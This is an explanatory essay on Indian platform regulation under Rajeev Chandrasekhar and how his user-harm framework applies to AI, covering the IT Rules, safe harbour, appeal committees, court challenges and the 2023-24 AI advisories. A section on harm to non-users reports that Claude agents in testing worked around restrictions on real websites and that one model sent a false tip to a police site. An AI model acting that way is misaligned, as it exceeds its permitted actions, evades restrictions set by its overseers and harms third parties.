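# Rajeev Chandrasekhar's "open, safe, trusted and accountable internet" framework and its application to AI

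## The four words and the platform law behind them

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) says its regulation of online platforms aims for an "open, safe, trusted and accountable" internet. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister there from July 2021 to June 2024, used those words to defend changes to the platform rules and then applied the same aim to artificial intelligence. The phrase has no legal force, but a platform that breaks the rules MeitY justifies with it can lose its protection from liability for what its users post. MeitY relied on the same rules when it wrote to companies about AI in December 2023 and March 2024.

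Chandrasekhar was Minister of State, a junior post under the cabinet minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. He trained in electrical engineering and computer science, and in 1994 founded BPL Mobile, which became one of India's major telecom companies. Since March 2025 he has led the Kerala unit of the Bharatiya Janata Party, India's governing party. In May 2026 he won the Nemom seat in the state assembly by 4,978 votes, according to ThePrint's *In his first Assembly poll fight, Kerala BJP chief Rajeev Chandrasekhar defeats* (2026).

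Chandrasekhar was using the phrase within four months of taking office. On 1 November 2021, according to Legality Simplified (2021), he released official answers to questions about the platform rules and promised all users an open, safe, trusted and accountable internet. MeitY had issued those rules, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), or IT Rules 2021, that February, before he took office. In June 2022 it proposed amending them. Its press note, which BananaIP's *Draft IT (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules Published* reproduces in part, gave the four words as the goal of the rules and "Digital Nagriks", or digital citizens, as the beneficiaries. The amendment was meant to address "infirmities and gaps" in how the rules dealt with Big Tech.

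A government release of December 2022, the Press Information Bureau's *Objective of Amendment in Information Technology Rules* (2022), added user harms, disinformation and crime as the things these citizens needed protection from. Chandrasekhar's written answer to Parliament on 5 April 2023, MeitY's *Call on Social Media Takedowns* (2023), repeats much of that passage word for word. The formula belongs to the ministry at least as much as to Chandrasekhar. The Press Information Bureau's *Government’s measures to ensure safe and accountable internet* (2025) shows that his successor, Jitin Prasada, began another parliamentary answer with it in December 2025, adding only that the users included children.

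In November 2021, in remarks that appear in Oneindia's *IT Rules*, Chandrasekhar defined an "open" internet as one free from both state influence and "dominant big tech influence". He proposed to secure the second freedom through rules making large platforms answerable to their users. The fullest account of all four words came in March 2023, when he presented plans for a statute to replace the ageing Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). The slides, MeitY's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), treat an open internet mostly as a matter of markets, covering choice, competition, fair access for start-ups, and limits on the power of app stores and advertising platforms. They group "safe" and "trusted" under one heading, with remedies for revenge porn, cyber-bullying and doxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them), age limits on addictive services, and the regulation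 of high-risk AI systems. For an accountable internet, they list bodies to hear complaints and appeals, transparency about algorithms, regular risk assessments and deterrent penalties.

Under safety and trust, MeitY also wanted a critical look at platforms' discretion to moderate fake news, on the ground of free speech. The ministry objected both to platforms leaving harmful posts up and to their taking lawful ones down as they pleased, and the phrase covered both complaints.

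### Safe harbour and its conditions

Social media platforms are intermediaries under the IT Act, which uses the term for services that receive, store or transmit electronic records on behalf of others. Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries safe harbour, meaning they are not legally liable for what their users post if they meet certain conditions. One condition is due diligence, and the IT Rules 2021 set out most of what this requires, as PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* explains. The government makes those rules under section 87 of the Act, so it can change what a platform must do to keep safe harbour without asking Parliament to pass a new law.

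Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses its safe harbour under section 79 and becomes liable to punishment under any law in force, including the IT Act and the penal code. The rule removes a defence but does not create an offence, so a court can hold the platform liable only if it has broken some other law or hosted something for which another law makes it answerable. The threat is still serious for a company that carries millions of posts it has never read. MeitY went further in its March 2023 slides, asking whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all, and The Hindu reported at the time that the government was reconsidering the principle. The slides also listed AI among the types of intermediary.

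Most of the argument about content turns on rule 3(1)(b), the list of what users may not post. In the version in force from April 2023 it has eleven entries. They include:

- obscene material, and material that invades another person's privacy;
- anything harmful to a child;
- messages that deceive the recipient about their origin, and misinformation that the sender spreads knowingly;
- impersonation of another person;
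- threats to the unity, security or sovereignty of India, or to public order;
- anything that violates any law in force.

The other entries cover matters such as copyright, computer viruses and unapproved online games. Neither "AI" nor "deepfake" (audio, image or video that AI has made or altered so that it passes for a real person or event) appears in the list. By December 2025 the ministry was summarising the entries on deception and impersonation as if they named both. The April 2023 text defines "user harm" as any effect detrimental to a user, but in this rule the definition applied to the entry on online games. Chandrasekhar separately used the idea as a test for AI.

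Until October 2022, an intermediary mainly had to tell its users about this list. An amendment that month required it to make "reasonable efforts" to keep such material off its service and to cause its users to do the same. Chandrasekhar said at a briefing, covered in Outlook Business' *New IT rules to put greater obligations on social media platforms*, that notifying users would no longer be enough. Separately, rule 3(1)(d), as it stood from April 2023 through early 2024, required a platform to take down unlawful material within 36 hours of a court order or a notice from an authorised government agency.

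### The argument for government appeal panels

The October 2022 amendment also created the Grievance Appellate Committees. Every intermediary already had to appoint a Grievance Officer to deal with users' complaints. According to ThePrint's *Panel for appeals & deadline to remove content*, MeitY argued in the June 2022 statement that these officers had handled many complaints badly or unfairly, that the platforms offered no appeal, and that the industry had no credible body to regulate itself. In October, Chandrasekhar said the government knew of lakhs of messages (a lakh is 100,000) from citizens whose complaints the companies had not answered. That figure alone does not show how many of the complaints were justified. He said the government was taking on its new role "reluctantly" because the companies' own system was not working.

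His second argument was that a platform operating in India could not have community guidelines that contradicted Indians' constitutional rights, wherever the company had its headquarters. The amendment accordingly requires intermediaries to respect citizens' rights under the Constitution, and names article 14 (equality before the law), article 19 (which includes free speech) and article 21 (life and personal liberty). These rights ordinarily bind the state, and the law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *MeitY seeks public comments on amendments to intermediary rules* praised the intent but called applying them to private parties unprecedented. The duty is also hard to reconcile with the new duty to keep misinformation off the service, because much false speech is lawful and the rules give platforms little guidance on which duty prevails.

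The central government appoints a chairperson and two whole-time members to each committee. One of the three is an official who serves by virtue of office, and the other two are independent. The government set up three committees in January 2023. The procedure runs entirely online, and a platform must comply with every order and publish a report confirming that it has.

### A deepfake complaint in early 2024

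To see how the deadlines work, suppose that at ten in the morning on Monday 5 February 2024 a schoolteacher finds a video on a large social media platform in which she appears to recommend an investment scheme. Someone has put her face and voice on another person's body. She complains to the platform's Grievance Officer.

The platform has until ten on Tuesday. Within 24 hours, it must acknowledge any complaint and take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove content that impersonates the complainant, which expressly includes artificially morphed images. This provision was in the rules before ministers began using the word deepfake in speeches. MeitY's *FAQ Intermediary Rules 2021* (2021) explains that the ministry let the affected person apply directly to prevent harm and emotional distress quickly. If a stranger had reported the video without acting on her behalf, the 72-hour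 limit of the 2022 amendment would have applied, giving the platform until Thursday. The limit for most other kinds of complaint was fifteen days. Chandrasekhar thought even 72 hours was too long and wanted platforms to act at once. Rule changes in 2026 shortened the deadlines.

If the platform removes the video on Monday afternoon, it has complied with this part of the rules, though it must keep a copy for 180 days in case investigators need it. It keeps its safe harbour, and under a proviso to rule 3(1)(d) the removal itself cannot count as a breach of the conditions in section 79.

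If the officer replies on Wednesday 7 February that the video is parody and will stay, the teacher has 30 days from receiving that reply, until 8 March, to appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee. She could also appeal if the officer had ignored her, but the drafting is loose on this point because the 30 days run from a communication by the officer, and there would be none. If she files on 12 February, the committee must "endeavour" to decide within 30 calendar days, by 13 March. This is a target, and the video may still be up on that date, 37 days after her complaint. If the committee finds for her, the platform must comply, but rule 3A, which governs the committees, sets no deadline for doing so.

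On the text of rule 7, the platform may have lost its safe harbour on the Tuesday morning, before any committee looked at the matter, if it had failed to take reasonable measures in time. It would argue that an honest judgement about parody was reasonable. Defying the committee's order would be a second and much clearer breach, but rule 3A gives the committee no power to fine the platform or to declare its protection gone. If the platform were sued or prosecuted over the video and pleaded section 79 in its defence, a court would then have to decide whether it had observed the rules and, if it had not, whether hosting the video made it liable under some other law. The IT Act punishes identity theft and impersonation, for instance, but the person who made the video is a far more obvious defendant than the company that stored it. Rule 7 also leaves unclear whether a platform in breach loses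 protection for the one video or for everything it hosts.

### Who should decide

Kapil Sibal, a member of Parliament and former information technology minister, attacked the amendment the day after the government issued it. He told the news agency ANI that the government had taken the television networks and was now taking social media, in a "comprehensive capture of media". The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected more narrowly that government-appointed committees would now have a say in what stays online, and described them as an added layer of censorship. The worry is that the government chooses the people who hear the appeals, even though it is often the subject of the disputed posts.

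In Lokmat Times' *Chandrasekhar rebuts Sibal's "capture of media" remark on IT rules* (2022), Chandrasekhar responded mostly by criticising the government in which Sibal had served, accusing it of arresting young people for online speech and opposing a right to privacy. He added that children and the elderly use the internet too and that platforms must answer to their users, and he advised Sibal to read the rules. His reported reply did not address the main point, which was who appoints the panels. Sibal had also claimed that the government would prosecute people for defamatory statements, and the government's press office labelled his claims "misleading". The amended rule supports Chandrasekhar on this point, because it puts its duties on platforms, and defamation, which ThePrint had included in its description of the list in June 2022, is absent from the list in force from 2023.

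The ministry's better answer was that users could still go to court. In its June 2022 statement, it kept their right to challenge a platform's decision there directly, so using the committees was optional. Chandrasekhar told Parliament in April 2023 that the rules provide no appeal or revision of the committees' own decisions. Citizens could instead petition the Supreme Court under article 32 of the Constitution, or a High Court under article 226, to enforce their fundamental rights.

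Court review is a real safeguard, but a weak answer to Sibal. A constitutional petition is slower and more expensive than an online form, and it comes after the committee has ordered the post removed or restored. Courts can correct a biased panel, but most disputes over a single post will not reach them, which leaves the final decision in those cases to the government's appointees.

*The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, by SFLC.in, another digital rights group, accepted the aim of an open, safe, trusted and accountable internet but objected to the method. It argued that the appointment of such committees and the qualifications of their members should have been debated in Parliament and set out in the parent Act, but the government had settled them by rule. The same complaint came up again, with more force, over the AI advisories,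 which were not even rules.

### The fact-check unit

On 6 April 2023, the day after Chandrasekhar's answer to Parliament, MeitY amended rule 3(1)(b) again. The amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep off their services any information about the "business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. The government had at least appointed others to judge on the appeal committees, but under this amendment one of its own units would rule on statements about the government.

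Kunal Kamra, a comedian and political satirist, went to the Bombay High Court within days, and the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines followed. Part of his case rested on safe harbour. Under rule 7, a platform that ignored the unit risked losing that protection, so it had a strong incentive to delete flagged posts rather than defend them. The government replied that the challenge was premature, that the unit would work from evidence, and that anyone aggrieved could go to court.

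Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023* gives the reasoning of the two judges who heard the case and disagreed. In January 2024, Justice Gautam Patel voted to strike the amendment down. "Anything could be said to be 'fake'," he wrote, and he thought platforms would not defend a user's right to an opposing view when they risked losing safe harbour. Justice Neela Gokhale voted to uphold the amendment. She read it as removing protection only when a platform kept up material that the Constitution already allows the state to restrict. In her view, the rule did not cover satire or criticism, and a court would remain the final judge. Her reading makes the penalty much milder, but it depends on platforms being willing to keep a flagged post up and defend it afterwards, which Patel doubted they would do.

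The government formally set up the unit on 20 March 2024, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. That September a third High Court judge, A.S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel, and the amendment was struck down. The rest of rule 3(1)(b), including the entry on impersonation, was not at issue. The government appealed in December 2024. On 10 March 2026, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal but refused to suspend the High Court's ruling. The case was still pending that July, when the government asked the court to hear it together with several challenges to the government's powers to order content taken down, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*.

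## Chandrasekhar's case for regulating AI by the harm it does to users

On 9 June 2023, at an event marking nine years of Narendra Modi's government, Chandrasekhar told reporters that India would regulate AI, like any other technology, "through the prism of user harm." According to PSU Watch's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm*, he called this a new philosophy, begun in 2014 when Modi took office, that aimed to protect "digital nagriks" (digital citizens). He said platforms operating in India would have to mitigate the harm they did to users.

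The definition of user harm in the IT Rules 2021 is very broad. The concept makes more sense as part of the argument Chandrasekhar developed over the next six months about who should be held responsible for a technology.

### The argument

He did not set it out as a formal argument, but his statements fit together like this:

1. AI is one more technology that reaches people through online platforms, and it harms them there in much the same ways as the rest of the internet does.
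2. Governments let social media get ahead of regulation, and serious harm followed.
3. The harm followed because platforms did not have to answer for it.
4. Platforms should therefore answer for harm to users, whatever technology causes it, and governments should see to this before AI goes the way of social media.

Most of Chandrasekhar's case comes from his speech on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. According to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), he told the other delegations that governments had learnt over the past 10 to 15 years that "by allowing innovation to get ahead of regulation", they had opened themselves to the toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation of social media. He wanted a new regime of accountability for user harm, whether AI or "the broader larger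 internet" caused it. DT Next's *We should not let AI spread misinformation*, which used another agency's report of the speech, makes it clearer that he wanted internet platforms to be accountable. At the June event, he said that section 79 of the IT Act, the safe harbour provision, had given big tech platforms "a free run" under the previous, Congress-led government.

The approach has advantages over a law written for AI. It needs no definition of AI, which is hard to write and soon out of date. A schoolteacher whose face appears in a fraudulent investment video suffers the same harm whether the forger used AI or ordinary editing software, and a rule against impersonation protects her in both cases. A harm test also avoids restricting developers whose products hurt nobody. That mattered to Chandrasekhar, who in the same speech called AI a "kinetic enabler" of India's digital economy. The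 approach also puts the duty on companies that the government can find and that have the means to act, which is seldom true of forgers.

His account of social media's history is weaker. If the protection of digital nagriks began in 2014, the government that began it still did not issue the IT Rules he relied on until February 2021, so the Congress-led government before it is not solely to blame for the delay. He also assumed that earlier rules would have prevented the harm, without saying which rules.

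The claim that AI reaches people through platforms fairly described deepfakes and chatbots in 2023, but it leaves out AI used inside other institutions. In his written reply to Parliament on 6 December 2023, MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), Chandrasekhar himself listed "bias and discrimination in decision-making" among the risks of AI. If a bank uses a model to turn someone down for a loan, that person has not posted anything or complained about a post, and there may be no platform involved.

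### What he dismissed

Chandrasekhar was much less worried about jobs. At the June event he said that AI would not threaten them in the next few years, though it might after five to seven. Firstpost's *Much ado about AI*, which seems to describe the same press conference, quotes him giving a range of five to ten years and complaining of "some melodrama around AI". He reasoned that AI was "very task-oriented, not very reasoning or logic oriented", while most jobs require some reasoning and logic. He accepted that it could already replace people in repetitive, low-level work, and said he was not ruling out wider losses.

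A month later, while opening a laboratory in Chennai, he was blunter. He told reporters he had spent the whole of 1999 hearing that Y2K, the feared failure of computers when the date changed to 2000, would wipe out the world. Now, he said, people who wanted to look at "the worst-case scenario of any innovation" were saying AI would finish off jobs. DT Next's *Comments about AI taking away jobs "zero, non-sense* quotes him calling the idea "zero, non-sense, bakwas" ("bakwas" is Hindi for rubbish). Y2K is an awkward precedent for him because companies and governments spent years repairing software before the date, which is part of the reason so little went wrong.

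The worst case he had in mind in Chennai was unemployment. He was impatient with worst-case thinking in general, but these remarks do not address human extinction or people losing control of AI, so they are not evidence of his view on either. His government did take part in talks about severe risks. India and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which stresses aligning AI systems with human intentions, according to the government's AI portal, IndiaAI (2023). ThePrint reported that Chandrasekhar would join a discussion of the misuse of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). That session covered biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023). On the summit's second day, he spoke at a ministerial round table about building a shared understanding of frontier risks.

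He seems to have brought the user-harm test to these meetings. IndiaAI quotes him speaking that day about safety and trust for users and accountability for platforms. It also reports that he and Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI, discussed user harm and promised to work together on it.

Chandrasekhar's description of AI no longer holds. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). A system that can do this is reasoning by any ordinary standard. Chandrasekhar was speaking in 2023, about AI "at this stage of its development", but he based his forecast about jobs on that description, so the forecast now needs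 other support.

The employment figures are mixed. One example is call centres, a large industry in India. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs put worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. But in the Philippines, one of India's main competitors for this work, the industry association counted about 60,000 additional workers in contact centres and business process firms in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

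Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) covered a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that also found a shortfall in the United States, with 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The study attributes this to a lack of hiring, not layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI or measures India on its own.

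His June 2023 prediction is therefore still unsettled, since its five years run until June 2028 and he allowed for job losses after that. His Chennai statement made no such allowance, and "zero" already looks too confident. Either way, his test would not help people who lose their jobs. A call-centre worker replaced by a chatbot suffers a real harm, but not as a user of the chatbot, and no platform has failed in a duty to that worker.

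### Acting early and waiting for harm

Back in Delhi two days after the Bletchley speech, Chandrasekhar repeated that "innovation must not get ahead of regulation". In the same briefing, according to DT Next's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*, he warned against demonising technology until "we regulate it out of existence". He wanted rules that were both early and light. A test based on harm seems to suit only the aim of light rules, because harm can't be measured until it has happened.

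That depends on how the government uses the test. It could wait for harm and then respond, which is what Chandrasekhar said governments had done with social media. Or it could decide in advance which kinds of harm matter and impose duties to prevent them. Due diligence under the IT Rules 2021 works in the second way, since a platform must make reasonable efforts to keep impersonation off its service before any victim complains. Used this way, a harm test is reasonably compatible with early action, provided the harm is of a familiar kind and someone can put it right afterwards.

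The two approaches differ most clearly over harm that is new or irreversible. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, holding the developer liable afterwards does little to remedy the harm. To act earlier, a government has to require tests before release and be able to hold back a model that fails them. It must then judge how likely and how severe a harm would be before any user has been injured. Biosecurity was on the agenda at Bletchley, so this objection was already relevant at the time. The risk assessments in MeitY's March 2023 slides were closer to this early approach, but they were only a proposal.

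Chandrasekhar was wary of taking regulation too far. In the same week as his December reply to Parliament, he told the Carnegie Global Technology Summit that governments "tend to overreact". CIOTechOutlook's *India Should Embrace AI's Potential Says IT Minister* (2023) quotes him as saying that India's position was not to "overly obsess and demonise AI" or to look at it only "through the prism of safety and trust". Five weeks earlier, at Bletchley, he had recommended a prism of which safety and trust made up half. The two statements are consistent, since he objected only to considering safety and trust alone, but his emphasis had changed with the audience, or perhaps over time. He also preferred that countries write the rules together, and expected a global framework by the next summit, in South Korea. That summit, in May 2024, produced declarations and voluntary commitments by companies,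 but no binding rules.

Vaishnaw, the senior minister, had apparently ruled out regulation at home. In April 2023, he told Parliament in writing that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", as Deccan Herald reported. Two months later, Chandrasekhar said India would regulate AI through the prism of user harm.

Chandrasekhar's December reply to Parliament shows how both could be true. He wrote that the government had "already established a framework" to protect digital nagriks from user harm, namely the IT Act and the IT Rules. He repeated Vaishnaw's list of AI's risks word for word but left out the statement that no law was coming, writing instead that emerging technologies needed a framework with "guardrails for ethical & safe use". The omission may mean little, since the members had asked about a plan or policy for AI and about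 global rules. On this reading, Vaishnaw was declining to write a new statute for AI, while Chandrasekhar was promising to apply the existing IT Act to it.

This position is coherent, but it answers the charge that India had let innovation get ahead of regulation only if rules written for social media posts also cover what AI systems produce. If they do not, AI was already ahead of Indian regulation by the end of 2023.

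The government continued to prefer existing law for another two and a half years. In December 2025 it told Parliament that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). But on 9 July 2026 S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said the government would begin drafting AI regulation, IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reports.

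On 8 October Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework, and promised a consultation paper within a month. User harm, which had been Chandrasekhar's test for regulation, was now one of several subjects Vaishnaw listed for it, alongside deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills, according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). By 6 December the paper was late, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

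### Harm to people who are not users

In 2023 most people knew AI as something that answered questions or made pictures. By 2026 companies were also running it as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, including on other people's websites. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that during testing or internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

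In one case from July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

Suppose the website had belonged to an Indian police force. If "user" means a person who uses the AI system, the only users were at Anthropic, while the police received the false lead in a murder inquiry. But Chandrasekhar's language allows a broader reading, because he spoke of protecting digital nagriks, meaning any Indians who use the internet. That would include the officer who opens the tip, so the harm would count.

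The IT Rules would be hard to use as a remedy here, because they bind intermediaries through the threat of losing safe harbour. Anthropic was running its own model, not handling other people's material, so it would have had no safe harbour to lose. No user had posted the false tip either, so a duty to stop users from posting such things would not have applied. The police could look to the general law on false information or negligence, but that law developed to deal with people who lie or are careless, and here software did something its operators had not asked for.

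Indian law sometimes protects people who are not users. The schoolteacher in the deepfake case can complain of impersonation because the video shows her, whether or not she has an account on the platform. The government could similarly give people affected by an AI agent a claim against the company that runs it. That would keep Chandrasekhar's principle that someone must answer for the harm, but it would create a new duty for developers and operators of AI rather than for platforms that carry posts.

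Since leaving office, Chandrasekhar has moved beyond the 2023 argument. In September 2026 he published *എഐയ്ക്കൊപ്പം വളരണം, സൈബർ സുരക്ഷയും* ("Cybersecurity must grow ...") in the Malayalam newspaper Metro Vaartha. He starts from an Anthropic report on people's misuse of AI, which predates the one on unintended actions. He cites its examples of disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and the misuse of biological research, and warns of danger to national security and democracy as well as to privacy. He adds that people can now connect AI to other software and have it perform several stages of an operation at once, so a handful of people can produce false material, turn it into video and spread it through many accounts.

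The culprits in his article are still people, but the victims of surveillance or a cyberattack need not be users of any technology the attacker used, and his proposed remedy does not depend on their complaints. He argues that voluntary standards are not enough and that India needs clear laws, accountable institutions and procedures to check that companies meet safety standards. He still does not want to stop AI, but he asks whether laws and safeguards are developing as fast as it is. Although he mocked people who dwelt on the worst case in a 2023 speech in Chennai, he now cites the concerns of Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who all run companies that build AI, as a reason to act.

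## The AI advisories of December 2023 and March 2024

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Narendra Modi told a gathering at his party's headquarters that he had seen a fake video of himself dancing garba, a folk dance from Gujarat. People close to him were forwarding it. Four days later, Chandrasekhar called deepfakes a "clear and present danger" to the safety and trust of Indians online, according to Lokmat Times' *Framework to be created or if need be legislation* (2023). He promised a framework, with new legislation "if necessary".

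That winter, MeitY worked through meetings and letters rather than legislation. In November, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, the ministry asked the largest social media platforms to take down deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected, which the IT Rules already required. After Chandrasekhar held two rounds of talks with the industry, on 26 December the ministry sent all intermediaries an advisory, a letter setting out what it expected of them.

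### The December advisory

The official release about this advisory, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023), calls the kinds of content that rule 3(1)(b) prohibits "11 listed user harms". The list was written for social media and had not changed, but the new label made it look like an application of Chandrasekhar's test for AI.

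Chandrasekhar set out the reasoning on 2 February 2024 in a written reply to Parliament, MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024). Harbhajan Singh, a member of the upper house, had asked whether the government proposed to regulate AI and deepfakes and, if not, why not. The reply opens with the aim of an internet that is "Open, Safe & Trusted and Accountable to all our Digital Nagriks", and repeats the phrase twice before citing any particular rule. Chandrasekhar says the government made the IT Rules to achieve that aim. He then points out that the rules prohibit misinformation and impersonation, and classes deepfakes as "another form of misinformation powered by AI". On this reasoning, platforms already had to remove deepfakes or risk losing their safe harbour, and the December advisory only reminded them of that duty. He says only that the ministry listens to views about whether a new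 law is needed.

Deepfakes don't fit neatly under the entry on misinformation, which covers people who spread it knowingly. The friends who forwarded Modi's garba video may well have believed it was real. Deepfakes of real people fit more easily under impersonation, which doesn't require such knowledge. The rules still covered most of the videos that had caused the alarm, so Chandrasekhar was largely right that platforms had a duty to act on them.

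He was less accurate in presenting the advisory as a reminder. The rules require a platform to tell its users about prohibited content at least once a year, as the lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, explains. MeitY now wanted a reminder at every login. It also told platforms to:

- warn users of the criminal penalties for posting prohibited content;
- state in their terms of service that they must report legal violations to the police;
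- let victims, or anyone acting for them, report violations inside the app;
- keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps.

The advisory's stricter standard for platforms mattered more than any of these. The rules ask for "reasonable efforts", but according to the February reply, the advisory directed platforms to "ensure" that users did not post prohibited content, as part of a policy of "zero tolerance" and "100% compliance". A platform that screened uploads carefully but missed one deepfake would therefore have fallen short of the advisory even though it had complied with the rules.

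### Gemini's answer about Modi

On 20 February 2024 Chandrasekhar said that India planned to publish a first draft of AI regulations by June or July, The Wire reported. Three days later an X user posted screenshots of Google's chatbot Gemini answering a question about whether Modi was a fascist. Gemini's answer, as quoted in Storyboard18's *MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar reacts to Gemini AI's response to query*, was that he had been "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". The reasons it gave included his party's Hindu nationalist ideology and its crackdown on dissent. Gemini was more evasive about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

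A journalist asked Chandrasekhar to take note. He replied on X within twelve hours that these were "direct violations" of rule 3(1)(b) and broke several provisions of the criminal code, according to Scroll's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply*. Google said the next day that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law," Chandrasekhar responded, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024). He added that India's digital nagriks were not to be experimented on. Telangana Today's *‘Digital Nagriks’ not to be experimented with ‘unreliable’ AI models* (2024) reported that the ministry was preparing a notice to the company.

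He had made a similar complaint in November, after Bard, Gemini's predecessor, described the pro-government website OpIndia as biased and unreliable. According to Scroll's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*, he said then that bias in AI platforms violated the 2021 rules and that aggrieved users could complain.

In both cases the offended party was the government or one of its supporters, although Chandrasekhar's case for regulating AI rested on harm to users. It is hard to find a user who was harmed in the Gemini episode. The person who typed the question was accurately told that an accusation exists, and was not defrauded or impersonated. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the technology policy outlet Medianama, told Scroll that a conversation with a chatbot is private, and that the chatbot did not publish this one. Madhyamam's editorial *Social media freedom calls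 for collective resistance* treated the affair as a free speech issue, in which a minister was using the platform rules against criticism of his own government.

A slanted answer can harm a voter, especially a few weeks before a general election, and a chatbot may give it to many voters. The more guarded answers about Trump and Zelenskyy are some evidence of a slant. But chatbots vary their answers to the same question, as Pranesh Prakash of Yale Law School pointed out to Scroll, so one set of screenshots is weak evidence. Prateek Waghre, who then ran the Internet Freedom Foundation, said the IT Rules do not mention bias. The rules do cover misinformation, but Chandrasekhar did not identify a false statement in the answer.

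Chandrasekhar responded that safety and trust are legal obligations and that platforms must obey Indian law. Google would probably not dispute that, but it needed to know which law Gemini had broken. Chandrasekhar did not specify in his posts which of the eleven entries in rule 3(1)(b) he meant, so his critics have the stronger argument on this episode.

They could also point to Krutrim, a chatbot that the Indian ride-hailing company Ola opened to the public on 26 February. Its founder had promoted it with a screenshot of its answer that India was a country before British rule. Aditya Mukherjee, a historian at Jawaharlal Nehru University, told Scroll that this was wrong. A pupil who relied on that answer would have been misinformed, which is at least a small user harm. Yet according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), Krutrim's errors drew less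 attention than Gemini's.

### The advisory of 1 March

On the evening of Friday 1 March, MeitY issued a second advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It gives platforms' neglect of due diligence as its reason and does not mention Gemini, but its vocabulary makes the connection fairly plain. Google had conceded that Gemini was not always reliable, Chandrasekhar had used the word against the company, and a week later the ministry created a category of "under-testing / unreliable" AI models. Companies could offer these to users in India only with "explicit permission of the Government of India".

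According to datenschutz notizen's *A Tale of Two Advisories*, MeitY sent the letter to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI), and ShareChat. But MeitY had addressed it to "all intermediaries / platforms" and had not published it, so other companies learned from the press about a requirement that seemed to cover them.

Chandrasekhar defended the permission step the next day. He said nobody launched cars or microprocessors without rigorous work first, and asked why AI had no guardrails between the laboratory and the public. This is a good question, and permission before release could have covered the new or irreversible harms that his harm test handled badly. But a car maker knows which tests a new model must pass, while India, as Tripathy points out, had no testing standard, certification or recognised laboratories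 for AI. MeitY did not explain how to apply or what to submit, and it did not define "unreliable". Because every chatbot makes mistakes, on a literal reading the whole market needed permission.

The requirement was also hard to reconcile with "open", the first word of the framework. Chandrasekhar's definition of the term ruled out state influence, but a ministry that decides which chatbots Indians may use exercises considerable state influence. In his posts that week, he mentioned safety and trust but not openness.

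### The backlash and the clarifications

The industry criticised the advisory harshly. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a "travesty" and "anti innovation", according to CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public*. Bindu Reddy, who runs the American company Abacus.AI, complained that a firm would need approval even to deploy a small open-source model, and predicted that it would have to file forms in triplicate. Pratik Desai had spent four years working on AI for Indian farmers and was training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases. He said he felt like a fool for thinking he could bring it to India from San Francisco.

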